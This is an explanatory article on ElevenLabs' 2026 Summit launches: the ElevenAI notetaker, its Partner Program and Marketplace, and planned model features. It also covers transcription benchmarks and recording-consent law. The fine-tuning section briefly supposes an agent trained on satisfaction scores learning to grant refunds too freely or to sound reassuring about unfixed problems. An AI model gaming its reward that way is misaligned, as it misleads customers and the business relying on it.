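# ElevenAI, the ElevenLabs Partner Program and the ElevenLabs Marketplace

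## What ElevenLabs announced in New York

On 11 November 2026 ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices and software for talking with computers, announced three new offerings for businesses at its Summit in New York. ElevenAI is an app in which teams take meeting notes, dictate text and hand off follow-up tasks. The Partner Program is for firms that bring ElevenLabs' products to large organisations and get them working there. The ElevenLabs Marketplace serves business customers and is separate from the older catalogues through which people license their voices to the company's users.

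ElevenLabs also made four announcements at the Summit about the underlying technology: fine-tuning, Interaction Engine, Memory and Routines. Five of the seven items announced were still previews or plans that day.

### The company

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. They had met as teenagers at Copernicus High School in Warsaw, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies. Staniszewski studied mathematics at Imperial College London and worked at the data company Palantir, while Dabkowski earned degrees at Oxford and Cambridge with a focus on AI. Both men grew up in Poland and were often frustrated by the bad dubbing of American films, according to *Investing in ElevenLabs* by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

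The first voice model came out in January 2023. ElevenLabs now divides its business into three platforms:

- ElevenAgents is for companies that want to build, test, deploy and monitor agents. An agent here is software that uses a language model to hold a conversation, by voice or in writing, and to take actions in other systems.
- ElevenCreative is for people who make things to publish. They use it to generate and edit speech, music, images and video, and, as ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative* advertises, to adapt the results for audiences in other languages.
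- ElevenAPI gives developers direct access to the audio models, so that they can build speech into their own software.

ElevenLabs' valuation has risen quickly. Its first funding round, in 2022, valued it at $9 million. By February 2026 it was valued at $11 billion, more than triple its valuation a year earlier, in a $500 million round led by Sequoia Capital, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026). On 30 September, ElevenLabs (2026) announced a valuation of $22 billion, set by a $300 million tender offer. In a tender offer, investors buy existing shares, in this case from employees, so the money goes to the employees rather than the company.

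ElevenLabs' valuation may rise further. Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November that the company plans a new funding round for early 2027. The same report put annual recurring revenue at $700 million. That measure projects customers' current payments over a year, so for a growing company it is higher than the money collected so far. The figure comes from one unnamed person, and ElevenLabs declined to comment.

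The rate of revenue growth is less clear. Stanciuc gives the previous figure as $600 million, reported in September, but Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, had already reported $600 million in early July. The latest $100 million therefore took either under three months or more than four, which would be quite different growth rates. Either way, investors would be paying a steep price at $33 billion, about 47 times recurring revenue. Synthesia, a London AI video company, raised money in January at roughly 29 times yearly revenue.

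Much of the growth has come from large organisations. They accounted for 55% of revenue in September 2026, up from 40% a year earlier (ElevenLabs, 2026). If that share still held in November, they were paying about $385 million a year. Named customers include Nvidia, Stripe, Klarna and Deutsche Telekom, and the governments of Ukraine and Greece have also rolled out agents. ElevenLabs says that five of the world's ten largest technology companies and five of the ten largest insurers use its technology in daily operations.

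ElevenLabs (2026) reported on 2 September that its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, and the company said in its later post on the tender offer that traffic had tripled since February. By its count of 8 September, it has also "launched 10 million conversational agents". That is about one and a half conversations per agent per week, so most of the agents must be experiments, demonstrations or abandoned projects, with a much smaller group handling nearly all the traffic. The number of weekly conversations is therefore the better guide to how much businesses rely on the product.

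### How a voice agent works

Suppose a customer calls her phone company to say she is moving house. As she talks, a speech-to-text model transcribes her words. ElevenLabs calls its models for this step Scribe. Other software has to judge when she has finished, which is harder than it seems because when she pauses, she may be done or may just be looking for the postcode.

The text then goes to a large language model, together with the phone company's instructions and the conversation so far. The model can write a reply or call a tool, a function the phone company has provided for tasks such as looking up an account or booking an engineer. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may call another tool or write its reply. A text-to-speech model then speaks the reply, and the cycle starts again. If the customer interrupts, the agent has to stop talking,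 discard the rest of its reply and listen.

Text passes between the stages, so a company can replace one model without changing the others. An older ElevenLabs home page, *The most realistic voice AI platform*, already offered customers a choice of any language model, along with turn-taking, tool calls and telephone connections. The language model, which decides what the agent says, can therefore come from another supplier, while ElevenLabs provides the speech recognition, the speech generation and the software that connects them.

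Working in stages lets errors carry over from one model to the next and adds delay at each step. If the first model transcribes a drug name incorrectly, for example, the language model responds about the wrong drug. ElevenLabs addressed the delay in the last stage on 28 September, six weeks before the Summit, when it released Eleven v4, its newest text-to-speech model, and a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) reports that Turbo takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to produce the first sound of speech, compared with 262 to 814 milliseconds for the other models in its comparison. That figure covers only the speaking stage. A caller also waits for the transcription, for the system to detect that she has stopped talking, and for the language model, and a slow account lookup can take longer than all of these.

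The main Eleven v4 model is built for expression more than speed. Users can describe in ordinary words how a line should sound, or add tags to the text for a laugh, an accent or a ringing phone. It supports more than 90 languages, and a voice recorded in one can speak the others with a native accent. Listeners preferred it in 65% to 81% of blind comparisons with competing models. Both versions were already live in ElevenAgents when the Summit opened, so they are background to the November announcements.

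### What was new at the Summit

*Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) is ElevenLabs' own account of the day. The company uses "interaction layer" to describe its ambition to supply whatever sits between people and AI systems, regardless of which company's model does the reasoning. The seven announcements were at very different stages.

| Announcement | What it is | Status in November 2026 |
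|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuning | Adapting language and voice models to a single company | Planned for "the coming months" |
| Interaction Engine | Software that manages the rhythm of a conversation and chooses language models | Previewed on stage |
| Memory | A lasting record of what returning customers have told an agent | Planned |
| Routines | Automated work before, during and after a conversation | Planned |
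| ElevenAI | A team app for meeting notes, dictation and follow-up tasks | In preview |
| Partner Program | A scheme for firms that sell and deploy ElevenLabs' products | Running, with applications open |
| ElevenLabs Marketplace | A marketplace for business customers | Announced on 11 November |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on a narrower set of examples so that it does better at one kind of work. ElevenLabs already does this for whole industries. Its transcription model for healthcare, Scribe v3 Medical, can tell cycloserine, which treats tuberculosis, from cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, and a version for financial services is on the way. The plan announced in New York would extend fine-tuning to individual companies. A business would provide data from its live agents and choose a measure to improve, such as reliability or a customer satisfaction score.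 ElevenLabs' researchers would then help it tune certain open-source language models and ElevenLabs' own voice models to improve that measure.

Staniszewski compared the arrangement to each company having its own system for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outcomes. A familiar problem with such training is that the model learns whatever raises its score. An agent tuned on satisfaction scores could learn to grant refunds too freely, or to sound reassuring about a problem it has not fixed. A business would have to watch for that, probably by tracking a second measure that it does not train on. The offer also depends on the time of ElevenLabs' researchers, and the whole company has about 800 people, so it may reach the biggest customers long before anyone else.

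Interaction Engine covers the middle of the process described above. It handles turn-taking and interruptions, and it can choose a different language model for each part of an exchange. It might use a cheap model to identify what the caller wants, and one of the most capable and expensive models only when the request is complicated. This could save a lot of money for a business with heavy call traffic, provided that the engine detects hard cases early enough. If it switches too late, the cheap model's mistakes will already have annoyed the customer.

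Memory will let an agent keep a record of a customer from one conversation to the next. After each conversation, the agent summarizes it in a structured entry, then updates the entry when the customer returns. Murphy's example is a phone subscriber who mentions in one call that he will move in March. When he calls again in April, the agent asks whether to transfer his service to the new address and retires the old address.

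Memory works only for customers whose identity the business has confirmed, and the business's existing customer database remains the main record. Memory stores details that the database has no field for, such as a preference for Spanish or for calls after five o'clock. This is useful, but businesses will end up storing personal remarks that nobody planned to collect, and they will need a way to find and delete those remarks when a customer asks.

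Routines will automate the tasks around a conversation. A Routine could screen a mortgage applicant and call back within minutes, or remind patients of appointments and offer a cancelled slot to someone on the waiting list. It could also email a report, update the customer database or start a new call from inside ElevenAgents. Of the four technical announcements, this one expands the product most, because ElevenAgents would do work that businesses now give to office staff or separate automation software.

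### An "enterprise ecosystem"

Murphy's post puts the Partner Program and the Marketplace together under a heading about "expanding the enterprise ecosystem". Both concern how large organisations find, buy and install ElevenLabs' technology, and neither is chiefly a way for voice actors or other creators to earn money. The new Marketplace is easy to confuse with an older line of business, a marketplace where creators earn money from their voices, which ElevenLabs had mentioned two months earlier in its September post about the new finance chief.

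The Partner Program also has a predecessor, the Commercial Partner Program, which invited applications from consultancies, system integrators and people who refer customers. A system integrator is a firm paid to fit software from several suppliers into a customer's existing systems. The new program accepts more kinds of partner, including cloud providers and investors. Members can already log in to register deals and take training, and ElevenLabs lists them in a public directory, where the consulting firms Deloitte and Slalom endorse the program. Ashley Kramer, who led enterprise sales at OpenAI before becoming ElevenLabs' chief revenue officer in September, oversees partnerships.

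ElevenLabs has good reason to recruit outside help. It sends its own engineers and researchers to adapt agents to a customer's language, industry and systems, which is slow work for a company of 800 people. Staniszewski predicts that within a few years conversational agents will be as essential to every enterprise as cloud computing or payments. If he is even partly right, there will be far more installation work than ElevenLabs can do alone.

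ElevenAI is for the staff of the company that buys it, unlike most of what ElevenLabs sells to large companies. The agents in Murphy's examples talk to people outside the company: subscribers, patients and loan applicants.

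## ElevenAI: meeting notes, dictation and follow-up tasks

ElevenAI combines a notetaker, which records meetings and writes them up, with a dictation app, which turns speech into text wherever the user would otherwise type. Companies usually buy the two separately. ElevenLabs is aiming ElevenAI more at teams than at individuals, so that colleagues can check what came up in each other's meetings.

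People must sign up and request early access to try the experimental preview, according to TecStudio's *ElevenLabs lança ElevenAI para notas de reunião e ditado em equipes* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report from the same day, 13 November.

### One meeting from start to finish

Suppose a sales team has a video call with a customer about renewing a contract. One of the salespeople starts ElevenAI, which records the call and can alert the other participants that they are being recorded. A speech-to-text model transcribes the conversation. This is harder than transcribing speech for a voice agent, because several people are talking, sometimes at once, and the transcript has to show who said what. The app then produces meeting notes.

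When the customer mentions a delivery problem from the spring, the salesperson can ask ElevenAI for the detail without leaving the conversation. Colleagues who missed the call can later ask questions about it or about earlier meetings. Apps of this kind usually search old transcripts for the passages that best match the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. A common failure is finding an old decision but missing the later one that replaced it. If the team agreed a budget in June and cut it in September, a question about the budget could bring back the June figure.

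The team can also pass work to an agent in ElevenAgents. ElevenLabs gives the example of drafting an email from the meeting notes. Stopping at a draft is sensible because a person can read the email before sending it to the customer.

Meeting notes can be wrong even when the transcript is accurate, because the summary has to identify what the group finally decided. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial notetakers for doctors. In one scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, and then decided on a wrist brace instead. The software's note recorded the thumb spica as applied.

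That was one mistake by one product, and ElevenAI was not in the test. But people also think aloud and change their minds in business meetings. Someone who reads only the notes has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, so an app is much safer if it lets people check the notes against the transcript.

### Dictation

When a user dictates, ElevenAI puts polished text into whatever compatible program is open, for example in an email or a document. ElevenLabs says the app works in more than 90 languages and recognizes industry-specific terms, in both dictation and meetings.

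Dictation is also easier to get right than a meeting transcript, because the only speaker is usually close to the microphone, sees the text at once and can fix a wrong word. After a meeting, nobody may look at the transcript until a week later, when everyone remembers the conversation a little differently. However, polishing dictated text can change its meaning. If a user says "I think we could probably manage Tuesday" and the app writes "We can do Tuesday", every key word is right, but the promise is firmer than she intended.

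Speed matters more in dictation than in meeting notes because the user is waiting for the text. Superwhisper's *ElevenLabs · Runs in the cloud*, a test page from a company that sells its own dictation app, lists a wait of 0.86 seconds for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 model. That is tolerable for a paragraph but slightly annoying for a three-word reply.

### Price, platforms and data

TecStudio's report gives no price for ElevenAI. Nor does it cover several other things that a company would want to know before letting the app into its meetings:

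- which computers and phones the app runs on
- where ElevenLabs stores recordings and transcripts, and for how long
- which colleagues can search a given meeting, and who decides
- whether ElevenLabs can train its models on the recordings

Gaps like these are normal in a preview, but the question about access rights matters more for this app than for most because its appeal depends on a team's meetings being searchable. A manager may discuss a pay rise in one meeting and a product launch in the next, and only the product launch meeting belongs in a shared archive.

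ElevenAI also had a low profile after its launch. In late November ElevenLabs was still leading its home page with ElevenCreative, ElevenAgents and ElevenAPI.

### The Scribe models

The quality of ElevenAI's notes depends first on transcription, which is presumably done by Scribe. The first Scribe model came out in February 2025 and covered 99 languages. ElevenLabs reported accuracy of 96.7% in English and 98.7% in Italian. It also said that competing models often got more than 40% of words wrong in languages such as Serbian, Cantonese and Malayalam. A model can therefore support a language and still transcribe it poorly, so a team that works in Serbian should test ElevenAI before relying on the "more than 90" languages in its description.

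Scribe v2 followed in January 2026, in two versions. One transcribes live speech with a delay of under 150 milliseconds, and the other transcribes finished recordings, according to Cliprise's *ElevenLabs Launches Scribe v2* (2026). A model with the whole recording can use later words to resolve an unclear sound, while a live model has to choose each word before the sentence is finished. A meeting app needs live text to answer a question during the call, and it could transcribe the recording again afterwards to get better notes.

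ElevenLabs released Scribe v3 the same week as the Summit. Murphy writes that its healthcare version recognizes thousands of complex medical terms "with much greater accuracy", but gives no figure.

Speaker separation, or diarization, is the part of transcription that matters most in meetings. The software groups stretches of speech by voice and labels them speaker one, speaker two and so on. Scribe v2 can distinguish up to 48 speakers. Attaching real names requires more information, such as the list of people on the call. Separation is hardest when several people share one microphone in a conference room, or when someone says only a word or two.

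Those short remarks can be the important ones. If a director answers "no" to a proposal and the software attributes the word to someone else, a score based on time hardly changes, because the word lasts a fraction of a second. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post on the French AI company's own transcription models, criticizes timing-based scores for speaker separation and argues for scores based on the transcript instead. The argument is sound for meeting notes, though Mistral has an interest in making it, since its model does well on the measure it prefers.

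*How your transcript knows where each word is spoken* (Murphy, 2026) describes Cue, the model that gives the Scribe family its timestamps. Cue matches each character of a transcript to a moment in the recording and can process an hour of audio in under a second. In ElevenLabs' own test, it was more accurate than every other model of its kind in all 29 languages. Precise timestamps let an app play back the exact moment behind a line in the notes, so people who disagree about what was said can check the recording.

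Scribe v2 customers can help the model recognize unfamiliar words by supplying a list of terms likely to come up, such as product names or clients' surnames. This is quick, but the model may then transcribe a listed term when nobody said it. Industry versions, such as the one for healthcare, adapt the model further, as would the planned fine-tuning for individual companies, though Murphy does not connect that service to ElevenAI.

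### How accurate is the transcription?

The usual measure is word error rate. Picovoice's *Speech-to-Text Benchmark* defines it through the edit distance between a correct transcript and the software's version, which is the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. The formula is:

**Word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken**

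In the contract call described earlier, a salesperson says this 20-word sentence to a colleague: "Okay, well, I think we can offer them a fifteen percent discount if they sign before the end of March."

One model makes a single substitution in 20 words, writing "fifty" for "fifteen", which gives it an error rate of 5%. Another makes two deletions and a substitution, leaving out "okay" and "well" and writing "by" for "before", which gives it an error rate of 15%. The first model's error rate is a third of the second's, but its mistake changes a 15% discount to 50%. If an agent then drafts the follow-up email from the notes, it may offer the customer half price.

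A transcript can have a word error rate of 0% and still mislead if it credits the offer to the wrong person. Speaker-attributed word error rate also counts a word as wrong when the software assigns it to the wrong speaker.

The published results that can be compared with rivals' are for Scribe v2. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, ranked Scribe v2 first when it released the second version of its transcription test, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Scribe v2 has since lost the lead. In September the Chinese company StepFun took first place for finished recordings, with an error rate of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

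| Model | Developer | Word error rate, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 ASR | StepFun | 1.7% |
| Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.9% |
| Voxtral Small | Mistral | 3.0% |
| Scribe v1 | ElevenLabs | 3.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 | OpenAI | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 ASR Flash | Alibaba | 5.9% |
| Nova 2 Omni | Amazon | 6.0% |

ElevenLabs has also lost the lead in live transcription. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) reports that the company's new model ranks first for accuracy among the 32 live models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which includes the live version of Scribe v2. Scribe v3 may regain the lead for ElevenLabs, but no lead looks likely to last, since StepFun cut its error rate from 4.7% to 1.7% in a single release.

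Real meetings are also much harder to transcribe than these figures suggest. Superwhisper ran Scribe v2 on eight sets of recordings and got an average error rate of 7.5%. The rate was 2.8% on one set of Australian English, 9.5% on spontaneous English speech and 11.0% on recorded meetings. Superwhisper offers Scribe v2 as an option in its app, so it has no obvious reason to make the model look bad.

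At 150 words a minute, an hour-long meeting comes to 9,000 words. An error rate of 2.3% would mean about 200 mistakes, and 11.0% would mean nearly 1,000. Most would be harmless. A language model writing the notes can often work out the right word from context, but not when both words make sense, as with "fifty" and "fifteen".

### The Fyxer trial

Better transcription seems to help sell notetakers. The best evidence comes from Fyxer, an AI email assistant that also writes meeting notes. Fyxer first tested ten transcription providers on audio from its own meetings, using speaker-attributed word error rate. ElevenLabs reports that it ranked first, with an error rate 20% lower than the comparison provider's. It does not give the underlying rates, so the drop could be from 10% to 8% or from 5% to 4%.

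Fyxer then ran a live trial with more than 6,000 organisations, some using Scribe v2 and the others staying with the previous provider. Of those using Scribe v2, 20.3% moved from a free trial to a paid subscription, compared with 17.6% of the others. ElevenLabs describes this as a 15% relative improvement, which is a gain of 2.7 percentage points, or about one extra paying customer for every 37 organisations. Fyxer has since made ElevenLabs its only transcription provider.

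The result is probably not a fluke. If Fyxer split the organisations evenly, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The size of the gain is much less certain. On the same assumption, it could plausibly be anywhere from under one percentage point to nearly five.

Fyxer's measures of overall note quality and product use stayed flat during the trial, so it is hard to see why more people paid. Perhaps the quality measure missed something users noticed, such as whether remarks were attributed to the right person. Or new users may judge a notetaker on its first few meetings, and one badly garbled name may be enough to put them off. It is not possible to tell from the published account which explanation is right. The account is also a customer story on ElevenLabs' own site, and companies seldom publish trials that went badly.

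The trial is only indirect evidence about ElevenAI because it tested an earlier Scribe model inside another company's product, with that product's summaries, design and price. It suggests that ElevenLabs can supply a good transcript, which was already fairly clear. It did not test whether ElevenLabs can build an app that teams want to open every day. Fyxer, now both a customer and a competitor, has more experience of building such an app.

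### Rival notetakers

According to TecStudio, TechCrunch named Granola, Wispr Flow and Fireflies as competitors to ElevenAI. All three were established before ElevenAI launched, and they have been growing more alike.

| App | Began as | Meeting notes | Finding things later | Work beyond the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenAI | Notes and dictation together | Records and can alert participants | Questions about past meetings, and recall during a call | Tasks through ElevenAgents, such as a draft email |
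| Granola | Notetaker | Captures sound on the user's device and expands the user's own notes | Questions about past meetings | Sends notes to other work tools |
| Wispr Flow | Dictation app | Names speakers and lists action items | Search across meetings and messages | Connects to ChatGPT and Claude |
| Fireflies | Notetaker | Transcribes, summarizes and analyses | Searchable record of a team's conversations | Tasks and workflows across email, chat and customer databases |

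Wispr Flow is the closest match. It became known for dictation and added a notetaker in August, three months before the Summit. Sharma (2026) reports in *The AI dictation app everyone is talking about* that it can also research the participants before a meeting starts and import a user's old notes from Granola in one click. The import feature is bad for every company in the market, including Wispr Flow, because it shows how easily customers can leave.

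Fireflies began with meetings and now also offers free, unlimited dictation, which makes it difficult for ElevenLabs to charge much for dictation in ElevenAI. Fireflies advertises that more than a million companies use it.

There are many other AI notetakers. IBTimes UK's *Top 5 AI Notetakers of 2026* (2026) compared Granola and Fireflies with three more products in October. In December, Notion, whose software many teams already use for documents and projects, launched a notetaker for every member of a team, according to AlternativeTo's *Notion launches built-in AI notetaker, bringing meeting notes directly into the workspace* (2026). It transcribes video calls, syncs with calendars and writes summaries. Built-in notetakers may be the hardest competitors to beat, because a team that gets decent notes from software it already has needs a strong reason to adopt another app, and slightly better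 transcription may not be enough.

ElevenAI's most distinctive feature is its link to ElevenAgents. A company that already runs its customer calls on ElevenAgents could, in principle, use what staff say in meetings to improve the information its agents use. For a company with no agents, ElevenAI looks much like competing products, except that it is the newest and least finished.

### An earlier product called 11ai

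ElevenLabs had already used a similar name for 11ai, an experimental voice assistant it released in June 2025. The names 11ai and ElevenAI are pronounced the same.

The Decoder describes 11ai as an early test version that carries out spoken commands through a web page. A user could tell it to plan her day and add the most important tasks to Linear, a project-tracking tool, or to research a company before a sales meeting. It reached those tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. 11ai takes direct orders from one person, while ElevenAI mostly works from what people say to each other. ElevenAI therefore has to infer what they want done and deal with people who never asked for an assistant.

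### Recording and consent

Those people are a legal problem for every notetaker. US federal law and New York law generally allow a recording if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person who starts the app. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. In Germany, recording a private conversation without permission is a crime.

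Video calls often cross these borders. In 2006 California's supreme court applied the state's stricter rule to a brokerage that had recorded calls with Californian clients from its office in Georgia. A salesperson in New York who records a customer in Los Angeles should therefore assume that she needs the customer's agreement. Californians can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving that the recording harmed them.

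People have already sued notetaking companies. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, filed a proposed class action against Otter.ai in federal court. He alleges that its notetaker recorded a Zoom call without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its models. He also objects that Otter relies on account holders to get everyone else's permission.

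Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies in Illinois that December under a biometric data law. The law requires a company to give a written explanation and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint, a record of the features that identify a person's voice. Cruz alleges that Fireflies collected hers in an online meeting although she had never signed up for the service.

ElevenAI's alert partly addresses this. Nobody has to be recorded in secret, and a person who sees a clear notice and keeps talking has arguably agreed. Under Washington state law, an announcement to everyone in the conversation counts as consent if the recording includes the announcement. But an alert at the start does little for someone who joins late, and a junior employee may not feel free to object when the boss is the one recording.

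Agreeing to notes also doesn't mean agreeing to everything a supplier might do with the recording. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit against Google over AI software that listened to customer service calls. She reasoned in part that Google had the ability to use the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. On that view, ElevenLabs' contract terms matter even if the company never trains on a meeting. A firm promise not to use the recordings would protect customers better than any alert.

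Illinois also requires a written release if the app makes voiceprints, and an on-screen notice does not meet that requirement. The app may not need a lasting record of anyone's voice to tell speakers apart within one call, but it probably does to recognize the same person from one meeting to the next. Adding speakers' names automatically, which users would welcome, could therefore create the legal risk.

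ElevenLabs has an extra reason to be clear about all this, because it also sells voice cloning. A few minutes of clean speech are enough to copy a voice, and a year of meetings contains hours of it from every regular participant. Nothing suggests that ElevenLabs plans to clone voices from meeting recordings, but a customer's security team will still ask about it, and about what a thief could do with the recordings.

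## How the Partner Program works

ElevenLabs uses the Partner Program to find outside firms that can set up agents for customers, and to reach large customers through companies they already deal with. For example, before an insurer can use an agent to take claims calls, someone has to connect it to the phone system and the policy database, write its instructions, decide which calls should go to a person, and make sure it doesn't promise payments that the policy excludes. ElevenAI requires far less preparation, and a sales team can try it as soon as ElevenLabs grants access.

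### Four kinds of partner

Consultancies and system integrators help a customer decide what an agent should handle, install it, and often look after it once it is live. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) was doing this before the program existed. In February, BCG (2026) announced that it would deploy ElevenLabs' agents for clients and build the technology into Deep Customer Engagement AI, an offering from its technology arm.

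Technology companies build ElevenLabs' models into their own products. In March IBM agreed to add the speech-to-text and text-to-speech models to watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for coordinating AI agents, according to IBM's *Enterprise AI Finds its Voice* (2026). ElevenLabs probably earns less per customer this way than from a company that builds on ElevenAgents, because IBM's software runs the agent and ElevenLabs supplies only the speech. But it reaches IBM's customers without having to sell to each one separately.

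Cloud providers list ElevenLabs in their marketplaces, where customers can often pay with money they have already committed to spend on cloud services. Google Cloud lists ElevenLabs and also supplies it with computing power. Radio World's *ElevenLabs Expands Enterprise Footprint Via Google Cloud* reports that the two companies agreed in February to a multi-year extension of their agreement.

Growth equity and private equity firms recommend ElevenLabs to the companies they have invested in, but don't install it themselves. A private equity firm that owns 20 companies can quickly introduce a supplier to all of them, and managers tend to listen to their owners. ElevenLabs says these firms benefit from faster growth and better efficiency at their portfolio companies, but doesn't mention a fee for them.

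### From application to a live agent

A consultancy that wants to start offering voice agents can apply to the Partner Program through ElevenLabs' website. The main program page gives no minimum size, sales target or joining fee, so the firm can't easily tell in advance whether it will qualify.

Its staff then train and get certified in Partner Academy, which must be fairly new, because in spring 2026 ElevenLabs was still advertising for its first manager of partner enablement (teaching partners to sell and install a product). According to Jobverse's copy of the advertisement, *Partner enablement lead at ElevenLabs*, the company wanted someone who had built such training from scratch, including certification, and who could "credibly lead a technical workshop". An Academy certificate should mean that the holder knows the platform. But it is too new to be strong evidence of how well the holder's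 agents perform, so a cautious insurer would ask for the number of a live agent and call it.

A listing in ElevenLabs' public directory probably helps a small consultancy more than it helps Deloitte, which large companies already know.

When the Rotterdam firm finds a likely customer, it can register the deal by telling ElevenLabs about the customer and the project before the sale. If ElevenLabs accepts the registration, it credits the firm with the lead. This is meant to prevent arguments about who found the customer. For example, the firm might spend three months persuading an insurer in Utrecht to try a claims agent, and the insurer might then ask a bigger consultancy for a second quote. If the consultancy gets the job, both firms could claim the referral fee, and ElevenLabs can use the dated registration to settle the dispute.

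The argument could just as easily be with ElevenLabs itself. Its own sales staff are pursuing the same insurers, banks and phone companies as its partners. How much protection a partner gets therefore depends on the small print:

- how long a registration lasts
- whether ElevenLabs' sales staff must leave a registered customer alone
- what happens if two partners register the same customer
- how much work a partner must do before a lead counts

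ElevenLabs' program page covers none of this, but other suppliers' rules give an idea of what is normal. Adobe's *Benefits glossary* lets every partner in one of its programs register "qualified sales opportunities" and offers financial benefits for doing so. Limiting registration to qualified opportunities prevents a partner from, for example, registering every insurer in the Netherlands and waiting for one to buy.

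In one published arrangement, TELUS Digital (2026), a technology services company owned by the Canadian phone company TELUS, became a preferred implementation partner for ElevenAgents in June. Its clients can contract with ElevenLabs directly for the platform, while TELUS Digital installs it, connects it to systems such as Salesforce and Zendesk, and handles governance. TELUS Digital also sends its own engineers to work inside the client's operations. After launch, it provides managed services, which means monitoring the agent, fixing problems and adding new tasks for a regular fee.

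A customer with separate contracts with ElevenLabs and a partner may not know which supplier is at fault when something goes wrong. If an agent quotes the wrong excess on an insurance policy, the cause might be a transcription error in ElevenLabs' model or a badly written instruction from the partner, and each supplier has a reason to suspect the other. Before launch, the customer should agree with both suppliers who will investigate errors and who will pay for them. It should also keep its own access to recordings and logs.

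### What a partner earns

ElevenLabs offers partners "referral fees and recurring revenue from consulting, implementation and managed services". The recurring revenue comes from customers, who pay the partner for these services. ElevenLabs pays the referral fees, but the program page lists no rate. It also lists no partner tiers and no margin for partners who resell the software, if ElevenLabs allows resale.

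ElevenLabs does publish referral rates for its separate, much simpler affiliate scheme, which is for people who recommend ElevenLabs to an audience, such as a YouTuber who reviews audio tools. According to ElevenLabs' *Affiliates program*, an affiliate earns 22% of what each new paying subscriber spends in the first 12 months. ElevenLabs' *Affiliate partner guide* lists that rate for the plans from Starter to Scale and 11% for the larger Business plan. At the 22% rate, an affiliate earns $264 from a subscriber who pays $100 a month for a year.

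An affiliate refers customers through a tracked link, without meeting them or installing anything, and gets credit if the visitor buys within 90 days of clicking. ElevenLabs takes the commission back if the customer cancels or gets a refund. Tracked links work well for someone who signs up alone with a credit card, but they would fail for the insurer in Utrecht, where a dozen people might discuss the purchase for six months and nobody clicks a link. For these slower sales, partners get credit through deal registration.

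Here is what the Rotterdam firm might earn from the insurer over three years. Every figure is invented. The 10% referral fee is close to the affiliate rate for the Business plan, but the real fee could be quite different.

| Source of income | Invented terms | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Referral fee | 10% of the first year's $200,000 ElevenLabs contract | $20,000 |
| Implementation | Four people for 30 working days at $1,500 a day each | $180,000 |
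| Support | $5,000 a month for 36 months | $180,000 |
| **Total** | | **$380,000** |

The referral fee is only about 5% of the firm's income, but it makes up a larger share of profit because it costs almost nothing to earn. If the firm keeps 30% of its service income after paying staff and other costs, it makes $108,000 from services and $20,000 from the fee, so the fee provides about 16% of the profit. The firm still earns most of its money from its own labour, and even a generous referral rate would not make up for the loss on a project that ran badly over budget.

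That gives the partner and ElevenLabs somewhat different interests. ElevenLabs earns more when agents go live quickly and handle many calls, while a consultancy that bills by the day earns more when the installation is complicated. A fixed installation price would remove much of that conflict, but the consultancy would then ask for a very precise work description and charge for any changes. Support contracts also help, because the partner keeps getting paid only while the agent is worth running.

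### What changed from the 2025 program

The earlier Commercial Partner Program included referrers. The new program has no separate category for them, though it still offers referral fees. It adds categories for technology companies, cloud providers and investment firms.

Most of these relationships predate the November launch, however. BCG, Google Cloud, IBM and TELUS Digital announced partnerships between February and June 2026, and Deloitte did so in early March, according to Call Centre Helper's *ElevenLabs and Deloitte Announce a Strategic Partnership*. The launch brought such deals into one scheme with a shared directory, training and sales system.

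Smaller firms probably gain most from this. A 40-person consultancy can't negotiate its own agreement or call someone senior at ElevenLabs when it has a problem, as Deloitte can, so it needs standard training, a public listing and a written procedure for claiming a deal. ElevenLabs said the 2025 program offered partners "tools, support, and partnership structure", but that description is vague.

### What partners have achieved so far

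Three partners endorse the program on ElevenLabs' site, and none of them gives a result from a customer.

Deloitte's endorsement comes from Jan Michalski, who writes that voice AI is helping clients automate customer service at scale. In March he led generative AI for Deloitte Central Europe, and he now leads the ElevenLabs alliance globally, so the relationship has evidently grown. The partnership was ElevenLabs' first with a Big Four accounting firm. Deloitte announced plans to build ready-made agent designs for common tasks such as customer service and debt collection, and standard ways to connect agents to business systems. These could save a client weeks of work, but Deloitte did not name any client using them or report any savings in the announcement.

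Sarah Duffy of Slalom, a consulting firm that also installs Salesforce's competing agents, calls the platform intuitive and says her colleagues learned it quickly. Her comments are useful to other consultancies deciding whether to train their staff, but customers want to know whether the agents solve callers' problems. Alvaro Chavez, founder of Judini, says ElevenLabs gave his company "a new service line: production voice agents". He presumably means agents that handle real conversations, but he doesn't say how many there are or who uses them.

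TELUS Digital's *How TELUS reimagined reactive customer onboarding as proactive care* describes an agent that phones customers during their first 90 days of TELUS home internet service. TELUS had found that new customers were often confused by their first bill, which includes charges for part of a month, and that people who installed their own equipment were more likely to leave. The agent explains the bill, points customers to the online account and tells them about a discount for linking their home and mobile services.

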